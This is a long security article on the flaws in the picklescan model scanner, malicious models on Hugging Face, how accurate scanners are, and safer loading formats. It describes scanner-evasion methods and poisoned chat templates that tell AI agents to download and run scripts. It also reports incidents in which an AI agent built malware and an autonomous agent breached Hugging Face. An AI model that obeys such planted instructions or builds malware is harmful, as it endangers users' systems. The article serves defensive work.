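A scan result needs a date and a version number because picklescan has changed quickly. Nearly all its recorded flaws were disclosed or fixed between February 2025 and March 2026, and people testing the scanner found most of them. The attackers caught on Hugging Face in 2025 and 2026 mostly used other methods.

### Before 2025

Trail of Bits released Fickling in 2021. It turned a pickle's opcodes back into readable Python so that a person could check what the file would do. It could also insert code into an existing model to demonstrate the attack.

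The first version of picklescan followed on 5 September 2022, according to Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*, which lists each release with its date and known flaws. Over the next two and a half years, picklescan had 20 releases and hardly any recorded flaws. Safety's *Picklescan*, a page in a database of vulnerable Python packages, lists one flaw from this period, which version 0.0.13 fixed in December 2023.

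The list is probably this short because few people were looking. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-245* (2026) describes a gap in the denylist that had existed since the first version and that nobody closed until August 2025. JFrog's 2024 search had already given people a reason to test the scanners by flagging around 100 suspect models on Hugging Face.

### Fixes in 2025 and early 2026

The press reported ReversingLabs' discovery of the nullifAI models on 6 February 2025, and Hugging Face changed picklescan so that it could report threats in broken pickles. Within weeks, Sonatype reported four flaws in picklescan. The maintainer fixed them all over three releases, and Sonatype thanked him for working "promptly and diligently".

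The table gives the main disclosures, with release dates from Snyk.

| Disclosure | Fixed version | Release date | First public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype's four flaws | 0.0.21 to 0.0.23 | 26 February to 9 March 2025 | 26 February to 10 March 2025 |
| Parsing flaw shared with ModelScan | 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
| JFrog's three flaws | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
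| Denylist gaps from several finders | 0.0.33 | 26 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Seven missing standard-library modules | 1.0.4 | About 2 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |

The fix for a flaw usually came out shortly before the public record of it, so a company that installed each release within a day or two would rarely have run a scanner with a published flaw. One of the flaws Sonatype found was an exception. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* dates that flaw's CVE record to 3 March 2025, three days before the fixed version came out.

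JFrog also published the date of its report, 29 June 2025. It dates the fix to 2 September, 65 days later, while Snyk dates the release six days after that, or 71 days after the report. Both figures are within the 90 days that many security researchers allow before they publish. The report arrived during a gap in Picklescan's releases, with none between 7 April and 10 August. Four releases then followed in 17 days, and the fix came at the end of this busier period.

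By the time JFrog published its own account on 2 December, the fix was three months old, and only people who hadn't updated were still at risk. JFrog's title still called the flaws "zero-day", which normally means a flaw that has no fix yet, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* repeated the term.

The late-December fixes came from more varied sources. OSV's *GHSA-cffc-mxrf-mhh4* (2025) credits Pinji Chen of Tsinghua University and Guanheng Liu with one of the advisories published on 29 December. A published solution to a puzzle from HeroCTF 2025, a hacking contest, made another gap public by including a way past picklescan. Fickling's denylist had the same omission. Vulners, a search service for vulnerability records, dates the Fickling entry to 16 December and lists version 0.1.6 as the fix.

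Picklescan reached version 1.0.0 on 9 January 2026, and Snyk listed no known flaws in it at the time. CVE records now cover six flaws in that version, including the one with the maximum severity score. Version 1.0.4 fixed the last of them in early March. None of the 58 CVE records for picklescan covers a flaw in 1.0.4, but flaws may still be found in it, as they were in 1.0.0.

### Why the yearly counts mislead

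vuln.today's *Picklescan* lists 56 CVE numbers for the scanner, and stack.watch has two more. That makes 58, the same total as RadicalNotion.AI gives in *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*. The table sorts them by the year in which the record appeared and again by the year in which picklescan fixed the flaw.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **CVE records published** | **8** | **50** |
| Gaps in the denylist or in how picklescan applied it | 3 | 48 |
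| Parsing mismatches | 5 | 2 |
| **Flaws fixed** | **51** | **7** |
| Gaps in the denylist or in how picklescan applied it | 45 | 6 |
| Parsing mismatches | 6 | 1 |

All 50 of the 2026 records for picklescan appeared between 17 June and 4 July, and 43 of them describe flaws that the maintainer had fixed the year before. Counting records by year therefore gives the false impression that picklescan became six times worse in 2026. CVE-2025-71348, the number for the denylist gap in OSV's record, is typical. The fix came out on 22 August 2025, and the CVE record followed ten months later. For two flaws fixed in version 0.0.25, the wait was more than 14 months.

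A vulnerability count also depends on the date. When its latest entry was from 21 June 2026, stack.watch listed 15 vulnerabilities for the year. Two weeks later it listed 50. Counts can also include duplicates. When picklescan 0.0.24 was current, Safety's page listed nine vulnerabilities in picklescan, but there were only five distinct flaws because four were listed twice.

Other projects besides picklescan also had a rush of new records. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number.

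Across both years, only seven of the 58 flaws were parsing mismatches, though they made up most of the records published in 2025. The other 51 concerned the denylist or the way picklescan applied it. These counts don't show how dangerous each kind of flaw is, because one parsing mismatch can hide any payload, while each overlooked function tends to get its own record. Five of the records concern a single NumPy module that version 0.0.33 dealt with all at once.

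A security team can better judge whether picklescan is improving by looking at its release dates and what each release fixed.

### Who finds the flaws and who fixes them

Sonatype, JFrog and Trail of Bits all sell security products or services, so finding a flaw in a well-known scanner is good publicity for them. Academics have other reasons, though money occasionally plays a part. Liu and colleagues received $6,000 from a Protect AI programme that pays for vulnerabilities in model files, and they had used the programme's catalogue of model formats to choose which frameworks to examine.

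One payment is too little evidence to tell whether bounties reveal flaws sooner, but it does show an imbalance in resources. A company that sells a scanner can pay for reports and employ people to act on them, while picklescan is free software, and DepScope's *picklescan* lists a single maintainer for the package. It had about 17,500 downloads a week in March 2026, but more people depend on it than that figure suggests, because Hugging Face runs its own version on the pickles that millions of users upload and download.

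The maintainer's work also grows with other people's libraries. One of the December flaws involved a wrapper function, and its finder first reported it to the joblib project. According to GCVE's copy of the advisory, joblib considered the problem unrelated to its own code, so the report went to picklescan instead. Joblib's position was reasonable, since a library can't be expected to make all its functions safe for untrusted callers.

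Sonatype and JFrog both praised the speed of picklescan's maintainer, and in December 2025 two releases came out on consecutive days. There is no public explanation for the four months without a release earlier that year. Because the project has one maintainer, an illness or a new job could cause such a gap. A company that depends on picklescan should watch for long gaps between releases and plan for somebody to add urgent denylist entries to its own copy.

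### Malicious models found in public

RadicalNotion.AI reports that 54 of picklescan's 58 flaws have a public exploit. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists none of them in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used them, because a malicious model that gets past a scanner raises no alarm, and its victims may never trace the attack to the model.

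In the nullifAI case, ReversingLabs found two models whose damaged pickles opened a reverse shell, and picklescan hadn't flagged either one. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than part of a working campaign.

Pickles mattered much less in the attacks reported in 2026. On 7 May HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal information from text. Users who followed its instructions ran a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and that six more repositories had a similar script. A pickle scanner could not have found the harmful code, because it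 was in the script and not in a model file.

The fake repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, HiddenLayer believed the attackers had almost certainly inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

On 24 November JFrog found a set of malicious models that an AI agent had built and uploaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the first model carried the same credential-stealing code in Python files and in two pickles. PyTorch's current default loader would have blocked the pickles. Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights and therefore no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging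 Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The only secrets known to have leaked were the agent's own, because it had tested the first model on the computer where it built it.

Two days later a researcher, Düzgün, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes two methods:

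- Two models had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the end of the model's data, where loaders don't read. An altered chat template made the model ask the user to run a command that would extract and start it.
- The other three had a chat template that reacted to a common phrase by telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Lab researchers had already shown that altered chat templates could avoid detection, but in this case someone was using them against the public.

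The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. The five models had 2,428 downloads, and as Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading one of these files does no harm unless the user also runs the command or gives an agent permission to run commands, and nobody knows how many did. Many of the downloads may date from before the attacker added the instruction to the template.

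Two other incidents involved Hugging Face but not model files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that early in 2026 criminals stored malicious Android apps on the site and produced a new variant about every 15 minutes. They appear to have infected thousands of people's devices. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the attacker had been able to change models or their labels, only users who had run their own scans and recorded hashes could have noticed.

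These cases suggest that attackers who want to avoid a pickle scanner find it easier to put their code somewhere else than to exploit one of its flaws. But the sample is biased because it contains only attacks that somebody noticed. A pickle that exploited an unknown flaw would be harder to notice than a suspicious script in a popular repository.

### Why stored models need another scan

Protect AI recommends repeating scans, both after training and before deployment, to catch changes to the model. Picklescan's history shows that repeating a scan is also useful when the file hasn't changed, because the scanner improves over time.

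In July 2025, the latest version of picklescan was 0.0.26, which still had 51 of the 58 recorded flaws. If a company scanned a pickle with that version, kept the clean result and never scanned the file again, its trust in the model still depends on a scanner with those flaws. Updating picklescan protects the company only from files scanned after the update.

Companies that don't update at all are worse off, and more flaws in old versions become known every few months. For version 0.0.20, released in February 2025, Snyk listed 27 known flaws in January 2026 and 34 after version 1.0.4 came out. All 58 CVE records now apply to it. Nearly all of these have public exploits, so an attacker who knows or guesses that a company runs an old version has many to choose from.

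The best time to rescan is after each scanner release, not on a fixed day of the year. Picklescan had 20 releases between 26 February 2025 and early March 2026, so this means frequent rescanning, but the scans are quick and need human attention only if a result changes. A company with a very large store can start with the pickles in use.

The publisher may also change the file. The account behind the two GGUF models with the hidden program created its repositories on 22 November, and the chat templates were harmless at first. The attacker replaced them with dangerous ones on 26 November. A company that had approved the models by name would have accepted the new version without another check. If it had approved only a file with a particular hash, the new version would have had to be checked again. The earlier copies are also unsafe, since they already contain the remote-control program.

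Rescanning the files in the fake OpenAI repository would not have revealed a change of payload. The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch payloads without changing anything in the repository.

A late alarm also calls for a different response from one raised before the model is used. After months of use, the payload may have run on every computer that loaded the model, and deleting the file won't undo that. The company has to find those computers, isolate them and replace any passwords or keys they held. It can do this quickly only if it has recorded which computers loaded which file, identifying each file by its hash.

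## How often scanners are wrong

Several research teams have measured how often scanners are wrong, and their results differ widely, mostly because they tested different files. Pradhan and colleagues found that ModelScan caught 84 of 85 malicious models from one collection and none of 3,000 from another. Picklescan flagged no harmless models in their test, but it flagged about a quarter of the harmless models in the test that *DITTO* reports.

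Researchers usually report false positives as a share of all harmless files and false negatives as a share of all malicious ones. The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on both rates and on how rare malicious files are.

### The main tests

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. ModelScan flagged 16 of the harmless models and missed nine of the malicious ones. Gaps in the denylist caused most of the misses. One of the nine arguably should not count as a miss. The file's structure ended the scan too early, but an ordinary load would not have run its payload either.

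The paper's text states at one point that ModelScan "did not report false positives", but its table lists 16. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran newer versions of several scanners on the same files. They got 16 false positives from ModelScan, matching the table, and traced them to its ban on `getattr`. Their paper is mainly about ModelShield, their own dynamic scanner, which tries to separate the system calls that a model causes from those of the surrounding software.

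Pradhan and colleagues took their harmless files from the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face and made 3,000 malicious files by inserting their own attacks into other models. *DITTO* tested three scanners on 706 harmless files from popular repositories and on nine malicious files.

| Test | Scanner | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
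| | ModelTracer | 0 of 252 | 40 of 84 (47.6%) |
| Ali and Case, same files | ModelScan 0.8.8 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
| | picklescan 1.0.4 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 5 of 84 (6.0%) |
| | ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 91 of 252 (36.1%) | 2 of 84 (2.4%) |
| | Fickling 0.1.11 | 252 of 252 (100%) | 82 of 84 (97.6%) |
| | ModelShield | 0 of 252 | 37 of 84 (44.0%) |
| Pradhan and colleagues | ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 of 3,000 | 3,000 of 3,000 (100%) |
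| | picklescan 0.0.32 | 0 of 3,000 | 3,000 of 3,000 (100%) |
| | Fickling 0.1.5 | 2,834 of 3,000 (94.5%) | 0 of 3,000 |
| | ModelTracer | 0 of 3,000 | 319 of 3,000 (10.6%) |
| *DITTO* | ModelScan | 4.2% of those it could scan | too few files for a rate |
| | picklescan | 25.4% of those it could scan | too few files for a rate |
| | Fickling | 99.6% of those it could scan | too few files for a rate |

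Ali and Case also tested DynaHug, a dynamic scanner that learns what normal loading looks like. It caught all 84 malicious models but also flagged all 252 harmless ones, because it had learned from text-generation models and most of the test files were not text-generation models.

Fickling passed 99% of clean files in Trail of Bits' own test but flagged nearly all clean files here. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different parts of the program. According to *DITTO*, Fickling's default list permits only a few of Python's built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`, while Trail of Bits had built a much longer list for machine-learning files. To find Fickling's false-positive rate, a company should therefore test it with the same function and settings that its gate will use.

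The 82 misses are harder to believe. Ali and Case attribute them to crashes and to PyTorch archives that Fickling couldn't read, but that doesn't explain how it flagged every harmless file. In a test by Pradhan and colleagues, Fickling flagged all 85 malicious models from a collection that overlaps with this one. The 97.6% probably reflects how the tool ran in Ali and Case's test more than its ability to recognise malicious imports.

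### Which malicious files

The 85 models came from *Models Are Codes* (2024), in which Zhao, Hou and colleagues searched Hugging Face for malicious uploads with their scanner, MalHug. Many of these models name notorious functions such as `exec`, so picklescan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85. The same versions of both scanners caught none of the 3,000 attacks that Pradhan and colleagues designed, because those attacks used imports missing from the scanners' denylists.

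The 3,000 files are also less varied than their number suggests. A third used one of 20 packages from Python's package index, a third used a single module supplied beside the model, and the rest used a single altered class. For a scanner that checks imports, the files therefore amount to about 22 different cases, repeated in a thousand host models, so the result can't show what share of real attacks a denylist would miss.

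The collection that Kellas and colleagues used has the opposite bias. Two earlier scanners had already found 82 of its 84 malicious models, and the researchers wrote the other two themselves to evade detection. Malware that nobody had detected could not get into the collection. One of the earlier scanners was MalHug, which used ModelScan and Fickling to pick out suspicious files for closer analysis. ModelScan was therefore tested partly on files it had helped to find, and its 10.7% miss rate probably understates how much it misses across the hub as a whole.

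A more recent search supports this suspicion. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They then gave the 41 to the other scanners:

| Scanner | Caught in the 2025 collection of 84 | Caught among the 41 uploads of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 29% |
| picklescan | 94% | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 93% |
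| Fickling | 2% | 80% |

These figures are also biased, because ModelShield selected the 41 files, so a malicious model that it missed doesn't count against any scanner. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it, three days after its upload. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. Even so, a company that scans recent uploads should expect results from ModelScan and picklescan to be closer to the right-hand column than the left.

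ModelAudit had the highest catch rate of the static scanners in both columns, but it also flagged 36% of the harmless models. Some of these false alarms came from ordinary dictionaries of weights that it misidentified as an exploit of a published flaw, and others from parameter names that resembled dangerous built-in functions. With this many false alarms, few companies could rely on it to block models without tuning it first.

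### Which harmless files

Pradhan and colleagues included a harmless model in their test only if Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged it. Those scanners include picklescan and Guardian, the commercial relative of ModelScan. Picklescan and ModelScan were therefore almost certain to score perfectly on these models. Limiting the test to text-generation models also helped, because it left out the object-detection models that cause many false alarms elsewhere.

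*DITTO* selected its 706 harmless files in the opposite way. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". Picklescan flagged 22.8% of the files it could read in the first group and all 21 in the second. Files that a hub has failed to scan may be unusual, and files chosen because a scanner had flagged them are certain to produce alarms. Picklescan's false alarm rates of 0% and 25.4% are best read as the results of an easy test and a hard one.

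The 6.3% from Kellas and colleagues lies between them, but it too depends on the mix of models. A quarter of their harmless files were YOLO models, which detect objects in images and often need `getattr`. A company that works mainly with language models may see far fewer alarms, and one that works with cameras may see many more.

In mid-2024, Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in about 362,600 pickle-based models across the whole hub and found no malicious use among them. If each use was in a different model, a scanner that forbids `getattr` would have raised a false alarm for about 1% of pickle models for that reason alone.

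The small samples also limit these comparisons. ModelTracer raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 1% would get the same result about one time in twelve. ModelScan missed nine of 84 files, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 6% to 19%, even before accounting for how the researchers found the files.

### What counts as malicious and what counts as a verdict

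The dynamic scanners look poor in the collection of 84, where ModelTracer missed 40 files and ModelShield 37. When Ali and Case examined ModelShield's misses, they found that many of the "malicious" models did very little:

| What the model did when it ran | Models |
|---|---|
| Only printed text | 16 |
| Wrote a file somewhere unimportant | 4 |
| Caused no harm in some other way | 3 |
| Failed because of a mistake or a missing file | 4 |
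| Needed Windows or packages that the test computer lacked | 9 |
| Contained no payload at all | 1 |

The researchers behind *DITTO* inspected the model in the last row too, and agreed that it was harmless.

Comparing ModelTracer's 47.6% directly with ModelScan's 10.7% is unfair because static and dynamic scanners check for different things. A static scanner flags a payload that prints a greeting because the file names a forbidden function, and this counts as a correct detection. A dynamic scanner checks for harmful actions and finds none, which counts as a miss.

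The broader definition is more useful for a gate, because a reviewer would want to know why somebody added code that runs when the model loads, even if the code only prints a word. The nine models that needed Windows or missing packages are misses under either definition, since they could do damage on a different computer. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected five of the nine.

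Studies also differ in how they count scans that don't finish. When 24 harmless models crashed Fickling, Pradhan and colleagues counted them as correctly passed. *DITTO* leaves unfinished scans out of its error rates and reports them separately. The choice matters a lot for ModelScan, which raised no false alarms on the 685 files without a Hugging Face result but could scan only 69.5% of them. A gate that fails closed would have blocked the other 30.5%.

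*DITTO* incorrectly reports an overall false-negative rate of 0.4% for ModelScan. ModelScan completed scans of only two malicious files and missed both, so the correct rate is 100%, though two files are far too few to support any conclusion. The 0.4% appears to come from dividing the two misses by all 499 files that ModelScan scanned, including the harmless ones.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of scanner. *DITTO* lists Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026:

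| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

A company that blocked only "unsafe" files would have stopped 21 files, while one that also blocked "caution" files would have stopped more than 3,000. The threshold also mattered when Pradhan and colleagues modified Fickling to accept the imports that PyTorch's restricted loader accepts. The modified tool still flagged 2,374 of the 3,000 harmless models, but rated all except four of them only "suspicious". Its false-positive rate is 79% if "suspicious" files are blocked and 0.1% if only files with more severe ratings are. However, blocking only the more severe ratings could let malicious files through.

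Each of these studies introduced its own scanner, loader or attack, which then did well in the test. That is normal in research, where people build tests around the problem they tried to solve, but it makes the rankings weak evidence about which tool to buy or install. The names can also mislead, because *DITTO* and Pradhan and colleagues both call their collection PickleBench, although the two contain different files.

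### Why most alarms are false

In March 2025 JFrog announced that more than 96% of the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were false positives. This is a vendor's claim about rival scanners, and JFrog gave neither the number of models nor a list of them, but independent evidence makes it believable. All 21 "unsafe" files in *DITTO* turned out to be harmless. In the search by Zhao and colleagues, harmless uses of `getattr` made up 3,775 of the 3,853 suspicious functions listed for pickle models (98%).

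The 96% is compatible with the 6.3% that Kellas and colleagues measured for ModelScan, because the 96% is a share of alarms and the 6.3% is a share of harmless models. When nearly all models are harmless, false alarms on even a small fraction of them can far outnumber the alarms on the few malicious ones.

ModelTracer raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models, but according to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged in an earlier search of Hugging Face were false positives. That search covered 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones. If both figures describe the same search, ModelTracer flagged roughly 88 models, about 74 of them wrongly, for a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, a test on 252 harmless models could produce no false alarms.

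Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of malicious files for each harmless one:

*odds after the scan = odds before the scan × (chance of this result for a malicious file ÷ chance of this result for a harmless file)*

For the odds before the scan, Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 they analysed, or about 1 in 7,800. (They had collected descriptions of 760,999 models, but couldn't download all of them.) ModelScan's rates in the test by Kellas and colleagues provide the rest. It flagged 89.3% of malicious models and 6.3% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by about 14. Applied to the whole hub, the numbers come out like this:

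| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 81 | 44,819 | 44,900 |
| Passed | 10 | 661,081 | 661,091 |
| All models | 91 | 705,900 | 705,991 |

About 1 alarm in 550 is real. A company that scanned 200 randomly chosen models a month would have to look into about 13 alarms a month and would wait more than three and a half years on average for a real one. The same effect is well known in intrusion detection and medical screening. People see that a test is right about 90% of the time and assume that its alarms are too, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

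The calculation is rough, because it applies rates from a few hundred pickle models to a hub that also contains safer formats and empty repositories. It can instead be restricted to pickle-based formats, in which Zhao and colleagues found 76 malicious models. If ModelScan caught 89% of those and its only false alarms were the 3,775 for `getattr`, about 1 alarm in 57 would be real. That is ten times the share in the first calculation, but more than 98% of the alarms would still be false.

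Some alarms are more credible than others. Apart from `getattr`, Zhao and colleagues listed only 78 suspicious functions in pickle models, such as `exec`, `eval` and `os.system`, which is close to the number of malicious pickles they confirmed. One model can contain several such functions, so the two counts need not match file by file, but they suggest that an alarm about `os.system` deserves far more attention than the average of 1 in 550 implies.

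### What a pass is worth

The second row of the same table shows how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is malicious. Before the scan, about 1 model in 7,800 was malicious. Among the models that passed, the rate was nearly nine times lower, at about 1 in 68,000.

This is the optimistic version, since it relies on a collection that favoured ModelScan. The figures that Ali and Case obtained from recent uploads, combined with the same 6.3% false-positive rate, make a pass look much less valuable:

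| Assumptions | Malicious before the scan | Malicious among flagged models | Malicious among passed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub in 2024, ModelScan catches 89% | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Uploads in 2026, ModelScan catches 29% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Uploads in 2026, picklescan catches 56% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 5,500 |

In the second row, a pass reduces the risk by only about a quarter. The base rates are minimums, because they count only the malicious models that MalHug or ModelShield detected. Models hidden well enough to be missing from those counts are also the most likely to pass the next scanner.

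All these calculations use a fixed miss rate for the scanner, as if attackers uploaded files without knowing whether it would flag them. Ali and Case instead assume that an attacker first tests a file on the static scanners and uploads only a version that passes.

A malicious file from such an attacker passes 100% of the time, whatever detection rate a benchmark reported. A harmless file passes only 93.7% of the time, because its publisher has no reason to check it first. Dividing 100 by 93.7 gives 1.07, so a pass raises the odds that a file is malicious from 1 in 7,800 to about 1 in 7,300. A clean result therefore provides almost no information, and it makes malice slightly more likely rather than less.

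Some attackers test their models against the scanner before publishing them, and others don't. Suppose that half of malicious models come from attackers who test first, and that ModelScan would miss 10.7% of the rest, which is the most favourable miss rate. About 55% of malicious models would then pass, and a clean result would lower the odds that a model is malicious from 1 in 7,800 to about 1 in 13,000. That is less than a twofold improvement, compared with ninefold if no attackers tested first. A gate can recover some of the difference by using a scanner version released after the file, since the attacker can't have tested against that version.

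## Controls that do not depend on recognising bad files

Attackers can make a clean scan result almost worthless by testing a file against the scanner before publishing it. Other controls avoid this problem because they restrict every model file, or limit what a payload can reach, without having to identify malicious files.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version supplied with PyTorch 2.6.0, treats models as programs and running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends that users prefer safetensors, run untrusted models in isolation, and check where the accompanying Python code came from.

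### Safetensors

A safetensors file has a short JSON header, which gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The format cannot express instructions, so a correct loader has nothing to execute, even in a file that nobody has scanned.

According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered an outside audit of the safetensors library together with EleutherAI and Stability AI. In *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report that two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the library for a week in March 2023 and found ten problems. None was of high severity, and none let a safetensors file itself run code.

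Two of the problems were parsing mismatches. The library accepted extra data after the weights, so a single file could be valid in two formats, and one program might load it as safetensors while another loaded it as a Keras model. (The audit report's PDF is itself valid in two formats, since it is also a ZIP archive containing four such files.) The header could also list the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such a header, but many other JSON readers silently keep one of the two entries. The format's specification now forbids both extra data and duplicate names. A gate should still open safetensors files with the official library, not one that guesses the file type.

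Safetensors does not cover the code and settings that come with the weights. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that three model libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, ran code placed in a model's metadata. All three companies had fixed the flaw by the end of July 2025.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, had a similar problem. Its `trust_remote_code` setting should stop Python code in a model's repository from running unless the user allows it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws that let code bypass the setting. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so it could load code that the check had missed. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed the flaws. Storing the weights as safetensors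 would not have helped, because the harmful code was outside the weights.

### Converting a pickle on a disposable machine

If a publisher offers only a pickle, a company can convert it to safetensors, but the converter has to open the pickle first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script called `torch.load` without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during conversion.

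The conversion therefore belongs on a machine that the company can afford to lose:

1. Start a new virtual machine that contains the converter, the libraries it needs and the model file. Give it no network connection and no credentials.
2. Load the pickle, with a restricted loader if possible.
3. Save the weights as a safetensors file.
4. Copy out that one file and delete the machine.
5. On a different machine, open the file with the official safetensors library and compare the names and shapes of the weights with those the model's code expects.

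A payload may run in step 2 and tamper with the output. But the worst it can put in a valid safetensors file is bad weights, and the attacker already controlled the weights. The check in step 5 is necessary because a compromised machine could also produce a file that has the safetensors extension but isn't a valid safetensors file.

Conversion discards everything except the weights, so the company needs trustworthy code that defines the model. The converted file also has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer applies to it.

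### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's `torch.load` has had a restricted mode called `weights_only` since version 1.13, and this mode became the default in version 2.6. It still reads a pickle, but it permits only basic types and a short list of PyTorch functions. If the file contains any other import, loading stops with an error.

This avoids two of the main weaknesses of scanners, because there is no denylist with gaps and no separate scanner to read the file differently.

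Weights-only loading has performed well in tests. It blocked all 84 malicious models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. Pradhan and colleagues tried it on 57 files that used the wrapper functions found by Liu and colleagues. It blocked all 57, while picklescan detected seven and ModelScan detected none.

The main cost is that it also refuses harmless models, and how many depends on the kind of model:

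| Sample | Refused by weights-only loading |
|---|---|
| 252 harmless models from 16 libraries (Kellas and colleagues) | 95 (37.7%) |
| 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models (Kellas and colleagues) | 219 (15.4%) contained at least one refused model |
| 3,000 popular text-generation models (Pradhan and colleagues) | 54 (1.8%) |

All 95 refusals in the first row came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote, and two versions of the YOLO object detector. The loader accepted every model from the other 12 libraries. A company that works with text may hardly notice the restriction, but one that uses YOLO will run into it immediately.

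The 219 repositories in the second row needed only 36 different unlisted imports in total. PyTorch lets users add imports to the allowlist, so a company could review the few that its own models need. However, the reviewer has to judge whether each import is safe, and approving an unsafe one creates the kind of gap the allowlist is meant to prevent.

Many users never choose whether to use weights-only loading, because a library sets it for them. Like NeMo, flair turns it off to keep its models working. Pradhan and colleagues report that FastAI and Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO models, also need it off. An engineer who calls one of these libraries may have the newest PyTorch and still load an unrestricted pickle. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` applies the restriction to every call, including those where a library has disabled it. Some models will then stop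 loading, and these failures show the company where it was exposed.

The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. OSV's 2025 advisory *PyTorch* describes how a model file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`, a setting that PyTorch's documentation had presented as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix.

In January 2026, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) described another flaw, in which a file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists version 2.10.0 as the fix and the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable. Anyone who upgraded to 2.6.0 to fix the earlier flaw therefore needs to upgrade again.

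Weights-only loading also does little against the attack in which an installed package replaces a trusted class. It stopped 39 of the 1,000 files that Pradhan and colleagues made for that attack.

PyTorch describes weights-only loading as secure "to our knowledge" but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors. Two serious flaws found in this mode in about a year support that comparison. It is still a far better default than unrestricted loading, and PyTorch says nobody should ever load an untrusted file with it turned off.

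### Allowlists built for each library

PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, tries to reduce refusals by working out what each library's models need. It starts with the source code of the class that the library uses for its models. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class it finds.

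The resulting policy lists the imports that a file may name and the much smaller number that it may call. For flair, the policy permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during loading. When a file names an import that isn't listed, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if its file contains unneeded details left over from training.

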